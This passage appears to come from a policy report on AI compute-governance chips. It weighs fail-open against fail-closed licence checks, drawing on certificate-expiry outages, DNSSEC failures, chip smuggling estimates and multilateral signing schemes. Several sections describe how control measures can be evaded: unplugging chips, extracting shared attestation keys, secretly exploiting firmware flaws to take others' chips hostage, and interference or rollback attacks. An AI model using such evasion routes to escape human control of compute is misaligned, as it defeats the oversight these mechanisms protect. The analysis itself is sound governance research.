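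The repair required a new certificate. Mozilla kept its root key in an offline device at a secure location, so an engineer had to drive there to use it. As at Facebook, a security measure that was normally sensible slowed the recovery. The engineers also made a few false starts with the certificate, each of which took an hour or two to test. They began to send out the fix in less than nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. It did not reach people who had turned off the feature Mozilla used to deliver it, or people using Firefox on Android, who had to wait for an ordinary update.

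On 9 March 2025, owners of Google's second-generation Chromecast, which plays video from a phone on a television, and Chromecast Audio, a similar device for speakers, began to see "untrusted device" errors. A certificate that Google had created ten years earlier to authenticate the devices had expired, as Thomson (2025) reported in The Register. Google (2025) had identified the cause by 11 March, started sending out new firmware on 13 March and declared the problem fixed on 17 March. The firmware moved the devices to a new certificate authority, according to PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?* (2025).

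Some owners had to wait longer because they had tried to fix the problem by resetting their devices to factory settings. One wrote on Google's support forum that this step was in Google's troubleshooting guide. Owners could not set up a reset device again without a new version of Google's phone app, which did not reach everyone until 20 March. The owner of a governance chip could also make a failure worse by trying to fix it, since restarting a machine with Petrie's embedded off-switch would erase its remaining allowance.

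Other owners found that they could set up a reset Chromecast by first setting their phones to a date before 9 March, though at least one still could not play anything. They were trying to repair a device they had paid for, but a governance chip's protected clock has to prevent the same trick.

### Windows computers that start anyway

Most modern Windows computers use Secure Boot, which relies on certificates in the computer's firmware to block untrusted software during startup. Microsoft issued the original certificates in 2011, and the first was due to expire on 24 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. If Secure Boot had treated expiry as Firefox did, every computer without new certificates would eventually have failed to start.

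Microsoft's engineers had avoided this. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (February 2026) explained that a computer with only the old certificates would still start, run normally and install ordinary Windows updates, but would no longer receive new protections for the early part of start-up, such as updates to the program that loads Windows. Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* calls this restricted mode a "degraded security state".

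PC firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks start-up software, with good reason. A computer's clock depends on a small battery that may be dead, and the owner can usually change the date, so a strict check would lock out honest people with flat batteries but hardly slow a determined attacker. A computer that cannot start also cannot download a new certificate.

Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date but still checks signatures, so it blocks software that no trusted party has signed. The danger from an expired certificate grows slowly, as people find flaws in old start-up software and Microsoft can no longer add that software to the computer's list of banned programs.

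Microsoft said how it expected the machines to behave four months before the first expiry date. The company also had a long time to reduce the number of machines at risk. It began delivering new certificates through monthly Windows updates, though a small number of computers needed new firmware from their manufacturers first. Petri reported that almost all computers shipped in 2025 already had the new certificates.

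A governance chip could use the same approach for part of its trust chain. Licences have to expire, because otherwise the authoriser could not turn the chip off, but the certificates behind the chip's firmware do not. If the chip ignored expiry dates on those certificates, it would avoid the mistake that Ericsson, Mozilla and Google made. But a stolen firmware key would then remain useful until someone revoked it, and an evader would try to block the revocation.

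### One root key for internet names

The closest working equivalent to a worldwide root of trust is DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's domain name system. A server called a resolver, usually run by an internet provider or a company such as Google or Cloudflare, looks up each web address for the user. A resolver that uses DNSSEC can tell whether someone has forged the answer.

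Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026), in *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, describe how a resolver checks a German address such as example.de:

1. The resolver already holds a public key for the root, the top level of the naming system.
2. The root vouches for the key of .de, the German national domain.
3. The .de domain vouches for the key of example.de, which signs the address itself.
4. If any of these signatures is invalid, the resolver must reject the answer and return an error. The user cannot reach the site.

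A bad DNS root key could make every domain name fail on every resolver that checks signatures. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, has changed the key only twice. It planned the first change for 2017 but postponed it for a year after data suggested that many resolvers did not yet have the new key. ICANN made the change in October 2018 and reported only minor disruption.

For the second change, ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Many resolvers accepted it automatically. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that a resolver accepts a new root key after it has seen the key in the root, signed by the current key, for some time. Software companies also include new keys in their regular updates.

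Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The known problems were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator whose mail servers ran older versions of the Ubuntu operating system and could no longer look up signed domains, so emails piled up. Another person found that his ASUS router's firmware contained only the old key.

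Two successful changes are weak evidence that the risk is low. If each change had a 50% chance of causing a serious failure, both would still succeed a quarter of the time.

ICANN also had 21 months between publishing the new key and using it, because the old one had not been compromised. An authoriser whose key had been stolen would have to move much faster. The automatic method would be little help, since a thief with the current key could sign a new key of their own.

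Devices in storage can also miss a key change. A resolver unplugged before January 2025 and switched on again after October 2026 would have missed the new key's introduction and would have only the old key. An engineer can update a resolver by hand, but if a hospital stored spare pumps with governance chips, its staff might not discover that the pumps needed a new key until they had to use them.

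### When a country's websites disappear

Failures are more common one level below the root. At about 19:30 UTC on 5 May 2026, DENIC, the organisation that runs .de, began publishing incorrect signatures. Resolvers that checked the signatures had to reject the answers, although the German websites were working normally.

Germans saw error messages that evening if their DNS resolver checked signatures, as Google's and Cloudflare's do. People whose internet providers did not check signatures were unaffected (IT-Administrator, *DNS-Sicherheit*, 2026), but the lack of checks leaves them exposed to forged addresses every day.

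Cloudflare's resolver also had something like a grace period. Resolvers keep copies of recent answers for a limited time. When Cloudflare's resolver could not get valid new answers, it kept using old copies past their expiry, so many popular sites stayed reachable.

At 22:17, after almost three hours, Cloudflare stopped checking signatures for .de. An internet standard, RFC 7646, provides for such exceptions through negative trust anchors, which tell a resolver to treat a domain as unsigned. Cloudflare used its own mechanism with the same effect. Neuteboom and colleagues acknowledge that this exposed users to real forgeries while the exception lasted. They thought the risk acceptable because the failure was widespread, DENIC's problem was public knowledge, and it affected every resolver that checked signatures.

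Two months later the Albanian domain, .al, failed too. Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) sets out the sequence for 3 July:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 14:15 | The operator replaces its key, but the root still vouches for the old one |
| about 17:00 | The operator removes the new key without restoring the old one |
| 17:15 | Cloudflare stops checking signatures for .al |
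| about 19:15 | The operator removes the root's record of the .al key, and resolvers stop expecting signatures |

The operator finally restored access for everyone by removing DNSSEC from the entire Albanian domain, and had not turned it back on when Cloudflare published its account. An authoriser that caused a mass halt might face similar pressure to abandon licensing.

This time Cloudflare also sent a code with each unchecked answer indicating that it had bypassed the signature check, so software could treat the answer with more caution. It had sent no such code during the German failure, and before it began bypassing the check then, a bug had made its resolver report a connection problem instead of a bad signature.

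This way of failing open works partly because Cloudflare controls it. Cloudflare stands between the domain's operator and the user, and it normally wants the check to succeed. Its staff can also read the news and talk to other operators. A governance chip has no such intermediary, and if its owner could make exceptions, an owner trying to evade the rules would make one at once.

A separate public body with its own key could grant an exception when thousands of unconnected owners reported the same failure. A single chip could not gather that evidence. Like an emergency licence, the exception would need a short time limit.

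### Frequency, breadth and repair

All five failures below involved a check that failed closed.

| Failure | Cause | Affected | Time to repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2, 2018 | expired certificate in a supplier's software | 25 million direct customers | almost 23 hours | software fix, then restoration in stages |
| Firefox, 2019 | expired intermediate certificate | millions of users | under 9 hours to release a fix, then 6–12 hours for most users | new certificate sent to browsers |
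| Chromecast, 2025 | expired certificate authority | second-generation and Audio models | 8 days, or 11 after a factory reset | new firmware and a new phone app |
| .de, 2026 | incorrect signatures | potentially millions of domains | under 3 hours for Cloudflare's users | Cloudflare bypassed the check |
| .al, 2026 | failed key change | potentially every .al domain | 3 hours for Cloudflare's users, 5 for everyone | Cloudflare bypassed the check, then the operator removed DNSSEC |

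Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, which are well known because they were large. Most small failures never reach the news, and neither do the many certificates renewed on time. The cases do show that expert organisations collectively make such mistakes every few years, and that Cloudflare saw two national domains fail within two months.

An authoriser for governance chips would have to operate for decades, so even a low annual risk of failure would add up. If the chance of a failure long enough to halt chips were 1% each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18%. At 5% a year, it would be about 64%.

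The number of people affected depended mostly on how many relied on the faulty part. Ericsson said the fault was in two versions of its software. Newer Chromecasts used other certificates and kept working. Nearly all Firefox add-ons shared one certificate, so nearly all of them failed. If every computing device relied on one authoriser, a mistake by that authoriser could affect all of them.

Judging by the repair times, a three-day grace period would have outlasted four of the five failures. Outlasting the Chromecast failure would have taken about a week and a half.

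But a grace period helps only if somebody notices it has begun. At Ericsson, nobody seems to have realised that the certificate mattered until the software stopped. If the software had silently kept running for three days after the certificate expired, O2's network would probably have failed on 9 December instead of 6 December. A governance chip would need to warn its owner and the authoriser as soon as it missed a renewal, while it was still running normally.

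Spreading out the checks gives a similar warning. Firefox checked add-ons at different times, so some users reported trouble while others still had working add-ons. If chips checked their licences at times spread evenly over a day, an authoriser that found and corrected an error within three hours would spare about seven-eighths of the chips, whereas it could spare none if every licence expired at midnight.

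### Differences that matter for governance chips

In all these cases, the people making the repair had a way around the failed check. Firefox could accept a new certificate from Mozilla after the old one expired, Chromecasts could still download firmware, and resolver operators could turn the check off. A governance chip would have few such workarounds because it is built to resist its owner. It would at least need to keep accepting signed firmware and new certificates after its licence lapsed. Petrie's firmware design could do this if its signature check kept working while the processor was halted.

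The repairers also had working computers, phones and cars, so repairs would take far longer than the table shows if a failure halted every device.

Frequent renewal would give governance chips one advantage over Chromecasts. The Chromecast certificate lasted ten years, long enough for the people who created it to move on and forget about it. An authoriser that issued weekly licences would probably find faults in the routine renewal process soon after launch. Rare tasks, such as replacing the authoriser's own key or a certificate that lasts for years, would remain dangerous. More frequent renewal also creates more opportunities for a fault in the signing service to stop chips.

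None of these cases involved an attacker, either, so they can't be used to estimate how often somebody would try to cause a failure if doing so could stop the world's computers.

### The missing failure rate

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets no maximum rate for false positives. It does suggest that a cost increase of roughly 1–2% might be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. It lists false positives under the same heading, as another possible burden on AI developers. That is reasonable for data centres, but a false positive on a ventilator could harm the patient.

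No published chip design seems to state a maximum rate of wrongful halts. The right maximum would depend on how many chips must work together. If each chip renewed its licence weekly, with a one-in-a-million chance of wrongful refusal each time, a person with one computer would almost never be affected. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have about a 1% chance of at least one wrongful halt each week, and about a 12% chance over a three-month training run. Among ten billion devices, about 10,000 would halt wrongly every week.

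An average rate also doesn't show whether devices fail separately or together. Suppose ten billion devices each lose one day in ten years. If the failures are independent, about 2.7 million devices will be out of action on a typical day, and their owners can borrow or buy others. If the devices share a faulty authoriser, all ten billion might stop on the same day and then run perfectly for the rest of the decade, which gives the same average.

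A useful specification would therefore limit how often individual devices fail and, separately, how often many fail at once. Manufacturers could test the first limit on a large batch of chips within months, but the second is almost impossible to confirm from experience. If simultaneous failures occur at random, an authoriser would have to go about 300 years without one to show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once a century.

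## How much evasion an open default allows

An open default would have spared O2's customers and Firefox's users their outages. The harm it does depends on how many people would exploit it. The best-documented example is web browsers, which for years ran a security check that failed open.

### A check that attackers could block

A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. If somebody steals the site's private key, the owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate. The revoked certificate still looks valid, though, so the browser has to learn about the revocation. Browsers used to ask the authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

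If a browser tried to check whether a certificate had been revoked and got no answer, it accepted the certificate anyway. Browser engineers call this "soft-fail", and they call failing closed "hard-fail". Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared the soft-fail check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. He explained that soft-fail protects few people because a thief has to intercept the connection between the user and the real website to use a stolen certificate, for instance by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, and can usually block the browser's request to the certificate authority from the same position.

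Attackers who can intercept traffic to the website but not to the certificate authority can also get round the revocation check, according to ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). The authority's signed replies stay valid for days, so an attacker can save one from before the revocation and pass it to the browser. An attacker who controls the site can also obtain new certificates from other authorities.

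Langley thought soft-fail was still useful for checking signed programs that arrive by email. An attacker who can email a victim usually can't interfere with the victim's internet connection, so blocking the check would take a second, harder attack.

The owner of a governance chip can block a check by pulling out a cable. People who rent chips in somebody else's data centre can't do this, because they don't control the network. If the authoriser ordered a chip to stop their work, an honest cloud company would pass the order on. With chips that fail open, the authoriser would therefore keep some control over customers but almost none over owners.

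### Why browsers did not fail closed

Langley did not want browsers to switch to hard-fail. Hotel Wi-Fi often makes guests log in through a secure page before they can reach any other site, including the certificate authority's, so a strict browser would have refused to load the login page. Anyone who knocked an authority's OCSP service offline could also have taken down many of the websites that relied on it.

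Hard-fail would have caused many failures even with a reliable service. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at its peak in 2025. If one request in 10,000 had gone unanswered, hard-fail would have rejected valid certificates about 34 million times a month.

Chrome instead stopped making most of these checks and began sending each browser a list of revoked certificates. An attacker can block the list, but has to keep blocking it from revocation until the attack. A complete set of lists would have taken up 2–3 gigabytes, according to Helme's *CRLite*, so Chrome's list is selective. Documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the list as mainly for emergencies. A list like this would do little to stop a governance chip's owner, who could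 keep the chip disconnected for years.

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas gave privacy as the main reason, since the authority could see from each request which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Running the service also took considerable resources. Google's own certificate authority postponed a similar step to May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025).

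### Expiry in place of revocation

Certificate authorities have also begun to issue certificates that expire sooner. In April 2025 they and the browser makers agreed to shorten the maximum lifetime in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Twenty-five authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

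| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| from 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| from 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| from 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Some certificate authorities are going further. Let's Encrypt offers an optional six-day certificate and, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, will cut its maximum certificate lifetime to 45 days by February 2028. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the shortest-lived certificates don't have to point to a revocation list. An authority can withdraw trust from one by letting it expire.

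A chip licence works like a short-lived web certificate. A thief who steals the key to a six-day certificate can use it for at most six days. Blocking the network doesn't help the thief, because the browser can read the expiry date without a connection. Adam Langley suggested on his blog, ImperialViolet, in 2014 that if certificates lasted only days, "revocation would take care of itself".

Browsers thus fail open when they cannot check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, and fail closed when the certificate expires. The CA/Browser Forum ballot justifies relying on expiry by calling revocation services unreliable and validity periods "incredibly reliable". Human behaviour is part of the problem, as authorities must revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances but, the ballot concedes, do not consistently do so. A chip authoriser might similarly hesitate to cut off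 a powerful customer. If licences expired, the customer's chips would eventually stop even if the authoriser did nothing, unless it had automated renewals.

Shorter certificate lifetimes leave less time to fix a failed renewal. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* suggests renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life. A 90-day certificate then leaves 30 days to repair a fault, a 45-day one leaves 15, and a six-day one leaves only two. If governance chips followed the same rule, an authoriser that wanted to give honest owners three days to recover would have to issue nine-day licences. An evader could then run a chip for up to nine days after its last renewal.

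### Evidence from chip smuggling

Nobody has yet deployed licensed AI chips widely enough to show how many owners would exploit an open default. The closest evidence is smuggling, which shows how far people will go to use AI chips against the rules.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI computing power equal to that of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI and 3% of the world's.

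Epoch AI combined two estimates:

- One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were on their way to China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it for undetected smuggling. The result was about 530,000.
- The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It gave about 700,000.

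The adjustment for undetected smuggling is the least reliable step. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and admits that the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Epoch AI's estimate is fairly close, but it used part of CNAS's method, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

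Trade records offer more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons.

The court cases show how much trouble smugglers will go to. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One of them, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. According to the indictment, he helped stage dummy servers for a US inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Super Micro is not a defendant.

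Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The research group C4ADS (2026) thinks its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, partly because it examined only six months of government records.

People who would build dummy servers to fool an inspector would readily unplug a cable, so the probability *q* that a failed check on an AI chip is due to evasion could be high. Suppose that 3% of chips are smuggled and have no licence, and that one licensed chip in a thousand loses verification in an ordinary week. Out of 100,000 chips, 3,000 smuggled ones and 97 licensed ones would fail the check, so *q* would be about 97%. If the authoriser were down long enough for every chip to fail the check, *q* would drop to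 3%.

An open default would mostly help smugglers in an ordinary week and honest owners during a mass outage. Usually only the authoriser can tell whether a mass outage is happening.

A high *q* is not enough to decide whether chips should fail open or closed, because most smuggled chips probably do ordinary commercial work. An export-control agency would want to stop them anyway, but someone concerned only with catastrophe might not. The figure also does not apply to hospital pumps or phones, which few people have any reason to smuggle.

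### Owners who can defeat the hardware

A closed default does not guarantee that evaders' chips will stop. O'Gara and colleagues think the hardware may have to withstand physical attacks by states, which they list as an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues warn that today's AI chips may need replacing if they prove too insecure to verify what they have done.

The two defaults would affect different evaders as follows:

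| Evader | Chip fails open | Chip fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer renting chips from an honest cloud company | the company can pass on an order to stop | the company can pass on an order to stop, or the licence can lapse |
| Owner who can cut a cable but cannot defeat the hardware | keeps running | stops when the licences run out |
| Owner who can defeat the hardware | keeps running | keeps running |

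The default matters most for owners who can cut a cable but cannot defeat the hardware. Today's smugglers seem to belong to this group. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes seemingly legitimate companies, relabelled goods and shipments through Southeast Asia. These methods take more skill in logistics than in electronics. But smugglers have had no reason to hire chip engineers, because the chips they sell already work without a licence.

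Locked chips would give them one. Epoch AI lists a reported resale of 4,800 chips for $230 million, up from the manufacturer's price of $180 million. The buyer paid about $48,000 a chip, about $10,000 more than the original price.

Petrie's off-switch is meant to resist a project with perhaps a billion dollars to unlock 10,000 chips. If unlocking them took the whole budget, each chip would cost $100,000 to unlock, about twice what the buyer in that deal paid for a working one. But if the billion dollars produced a cheap method that worked on every chip, smugglers could spread the cost over 660,000 chips and pay about $1,500 each. A closed default would therefore deter smugglers only if each additional chip remained expensive to unlock after they had found a method.

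Evaders could also buy chips without locks, but for now they would struggle to find enough. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026.

### Keys that honest devices share

Researchers have broken attestation on commercial processors, so an authoriser has to plan for somebody extracting a chip's attestation key and using it to make a forbidden machine look like a genuine, compliant chip.

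If every chip has its own key, the authoriser can revoke a stolen key and affect only one chip. But designers sometimes protect owners' privacy by giving many devices the same key, so that a signature doesn't reveal which device made it. Revoking a stolen key then affects every device that shares it.

Suppose 100,000 chips share a key and an evader extracts it from one of them. If the authoriser revokes the key and the chips fail closed, the 99,999 chips that weren't broken into stop too. If it leaves the key in place, the evader can keep producing false statements. With ten million chips divided into groups of this size, an attacker would need to break into only 100 chips, one from each group, to present the authoriser with the same choice for all ten million.

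Failing open would keep the honest chips running while their owners obtained new keys, but it would also keep the evader's machines running. The authoriser could try to replace the shared key before revoking it, but it would have to give the new key only to honest chips, and it could no longer use the old key to identify them. Each chip would therefore need a second, unique secret used only for recovery.

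Unique keys do not help if the fault is in the chip's design, because an attacker can extract each chip's key in the same way. The manufacturer might be able to fix the fault with new firmware. If the fault is in the circuitry, the authoriser would have to either halt every chip of that model or keep trusting chips it knows are insecure until their owners replace them.

### One chip or thousands

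The smuggling cases in Epoch AI's database range from a college student with six chips to the Super Micro case, which involved perhaps 80,000. The student's chips were older and weaker, and the six together had the computing power of about two H100s. Even at full speed, they would need about 800 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the flexHEG designers give as an example of a training limit. The Super Micro chips could do it in about four days if they all worked together at full speed. Real training would take longer, but still far less than a year.

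Two large alleged smuggling cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions. Small deals are easier to miss, though. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and many sellers handled dozens of chips a month.

The verification proposals target large users. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, want to focus on frontier developers, who may train a system on more than 100,000 H100s. One person evading the rules with one chip does little to undermine such plans, unless the same method works on thousands of chips.

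Cutting a cable works as well on thousands of chips as on a few, because one switch can disconnect a whole building. Breaking into tamper-proof enclosures takes separate work on each device, and every attempt risks destroying a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. With an open default, the people the proposals are mainly meant to stop could avoid that work and risk. The student would get the use of six chips, which could not train a frontier model in a lifetime.

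## Who could use a closed default to stop other people's computers

If chips fail closed, a lapsed licence would stop a hospital's chips as well as a smuggler's. An authoriser can therefore stop any device by declining to sign its licence, without stealing a key or finding a flaw in the hardware. It can also stop every device by declining to renew the rules they all share.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting the main parties to an agreement approve or deny renewals based on current risk levels, legal status or compliance with safety protocols. These grounds are broad enough that a government could present many political refusals as ordinary enforcement.

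### Rules that expire unless everyone signs

Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement in which states jointly set a ruleset, the list of things that chips may and may not compute. In its basic form it works like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the authorisers' public keys in each guarantee processor. The authorisers would probably be a few major states or groups of states.
2. A new ruleset arrives as a firmware update. The chip accepts it only if every authoriser has signed it.
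3. Each update specifies its own lifetime, for example three months.
4. If the lifetime ends before the owner has installed another update, the chip locks.

Requiring every signature is meant to prevent abuse. Under majority voting, several states could pass a ruleset that slowed a type of chip or AI model used mainly by a rival, perhaps to force the rival to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. A bloc of smaller states could share one signature.

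The expiry date makes owners install stricter rules. Without it, one state could quietly wait until the others had installed a new restriction, and would then be the only one able to break it.

Together, the two features mean that if negotiators cannot agree on the next ruleset in time, every chip locks, even if nobody has broken a rule. A state with few AI chips would lose the least, so it could demand major concessions in return for signing.

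### The hostage case

A state that refuses to sign normally locks its own chips too, which gives it a good reason not to refuse. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips and so no longer has this reason.

Suppose a ruleset expires on 31 March. In February, one state's engineers secretly find a firmware flaw that frees all its chips from the controls. In March, the state objects to the next ruleset and declines to sign it. On 1 April, everyone else's chips lock while its own keep running. The state can now set the terms for signing, and the others may think they are in an ordinary dispute about the rules.

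The other states could not quickly build replacements, since no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. They could try to break into their own chips, but they would start months behind. Aarne and Petrie fear that a one-sided escape from the rules could drive states to drastic and destabilising action. They add that the mere possibility might keep important states from joining.

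If chips failed open when a ruleset expired, nobody could take them hostage, but owners could also ignore every new restriction.

### Letting the old rules continue

Aarne and Petrie's main proposed remedy is to let authorisers extend the current ruleset with fewer signatures than a new ruleset needs. In the simplest version, one signature is enough. Chips would then lock only if every authoriser refused, which defeats the hostage-taker.

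However, any authoriser could use the same power to cheat. If they all signed a stricter ruleset after discovering a new danger, one of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old ruleset and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

If an extension requires a majority, a party that wants to cheat can't get one without help. But a large enough group can again withhold extensions to force concessions from the others. With three authorisers, any two could refuse together and make demands of the third.

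A third remedy is for chips to attest which firmware version they are running. But a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit when they were really in a secret data centre. Authorisers could then deny licences to the missing chips, which Aarne and Petrie think would help rebuild confidence if the loss was genuine. Denying those licences would also require a system that can switch off individual devices.

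Under the last remedy, each authoriser would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbered or dated everything it signed and could not sign two conflicting approvals. This would directly prevent secret extensions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. Backups would be difficult, because two devices holding copies of the same key would have to agree on what each had already signed. The hostage case also assumes a state able to defeat guarantee processors, and such a state might be able to defeat the one that holds its signing key.

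Even if an extension kept everyone's chips running, the state that had escaped would still be the only one free of the rules. It could also keep its rivals under the old ruleset by refusing to sign new ones.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an arrangement in which no outsider could stop a state's chips by withholding a signature. Each state would bind its own chips to certain rules for a fixed period if the others did the same. The states could promise to renew well before the period ended, so that one planning to leave would give the others some warning. The arrangement fails open because the chips would be free of a commitment once it expired, so it suits states that can watch each other closely and respond in time.

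### The case for a veto

Some people might want every major power to be able to stop the AI industry. Aarne and Petrie describe this view without fully endorsing it. AI development could affect the whole world and might threaten humanity's existence, so perhaps it should continue only if all the major stakeholders consent. On this view, chips that lock after talks fail are working correctly.

If every authoriser must sign a new ruleset and the chips lock when talks fail, the authoriser most worried about AI can stop everyone's computers by refusing to sign. If the old ruleset continues instead, that authoriser loses this power, and the one least worried about AI can block any new restriction. Adding authorisers makes both problems worse, since a larger group is likely to include more extreme opinions.

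Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use such a veto regularly. Its value would lie in bargaining, because a state falling behind could use it to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They compare it to a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from racing ahead. A veto over chips would be a less destructive deterrent. States could also limit the veto to new kinds of training run or larger deployments of existing models, though this would be harder to build than a plain off-switch.

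The argument is reasonable for chips used in frontier research, but a baseline ruleset would have to keep ventilators and other critical machines running.

Governments would control the signatures, and most people affected by AI would have little say in how their government used its own. A government could also withhold its signature over an unrelated issue, such as a trade dispute, and the chips would still lock.

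### Whether states would keep to the agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to test whether an agreement could last. Two rival blocs each choose whether to keep the agreement or secretly break it. When one discovers that the other has broken it, both race to dominate AI.

The model gives a value of 1 to the outcome in which both keep the agreement. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *d* the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the probability that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Breaking the agreement is then a bad bet if

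*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe might be 10%. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An uncoordinated race would presumably be riskier than that. With these values, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 0.74. A state would need odds of about three to one in its favour for cheating to make sense, and Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such odds very unlikely.

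The result depends heavily on how much states value winning. If winning is worth 2 and the risk of catastrophe stays at 10%, the limit on *p* falls to 0.56.

The appendix also contains a mistake in its formula for the level of risk above which cheating is never worthwhile, however likely the cheat is to win. It gives 1/*W*, but the correct solution to the inequality is 1 − 1/*W*. If *W*, the value of winning, were 4, the threshold would be 75%, not 25%. The mistake doesn't affect the 0.74 result.

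Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it would be. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing were worth 0.5, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

The model does not treat the hostage case separately, but it can show how dangerous that case is. A state that could lock its rival's chips while its own kept running might be almost certain to win. With *p* close to 1 and winning worth 1.5, the agreement would be stable only if the risk of catastrophe were above one in three. The risk might also be lower than in an ordinary race, since a state with a large lead could give up some of it to work on safety.

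Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce, mainly because of such one-sided escapes. A state that caught its rival cheating under a verification agreement could use its own unrestricted chips at once, whereas under enforced rules it would first have to find a way to unlock its chips.

A drawback of unrestricted chips is that both sides could immediately start a dangerous race if the agreement collapsed. Enforcement would also be better than unrestricted chips if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid advantage particularly plausible.

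A state that was already ahead might not join. If it had an 80% chance of winning and valued victory at 1.5, it would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. Its rival could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

### Outsiders who provoke a halt

People without signing authority could also exploit a closed default by making the check fail. Destroying the signing keys would do the most damage, which is why Petrie wants backups of them.

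A rule that every authoriser must sign makes this attack easier, because an attacker can block all new rulesets by destroying one authoriser's keys. The others might then be unable to replace them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that an update can change who may approve later updates. But if every authoriser must sign that update too, it needs a signature from the destroyed keys.

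One solution would be to let the remaining authorisers replace a lost key after a waiting period. During that time, a state that still had its key could object, which would stop the others from using the procedure to expel it.

An attacker could also try to disable a chip by setting off its own protections. In Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, hardware security engineer Alric Althoff warns that someone can use electromagnetic interference to make a random-number generator fail its built-in health test, which is meant to improve security. After enough failures, the device disables itself.

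Attackers can also stop a program by tampering with its stored data. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a technical report on secure storage, discusses attacks that replace a program's data with an older copy. A program that detects the swap will never run on the old data, but it may have lost the current data and be unable to continue, in which case the attacker has shut it down. A better system can also recover the current data. A governance chip that kept a record of spent licences would need to be able to recover that record, or anyone who could tamper with it could halt the chip.

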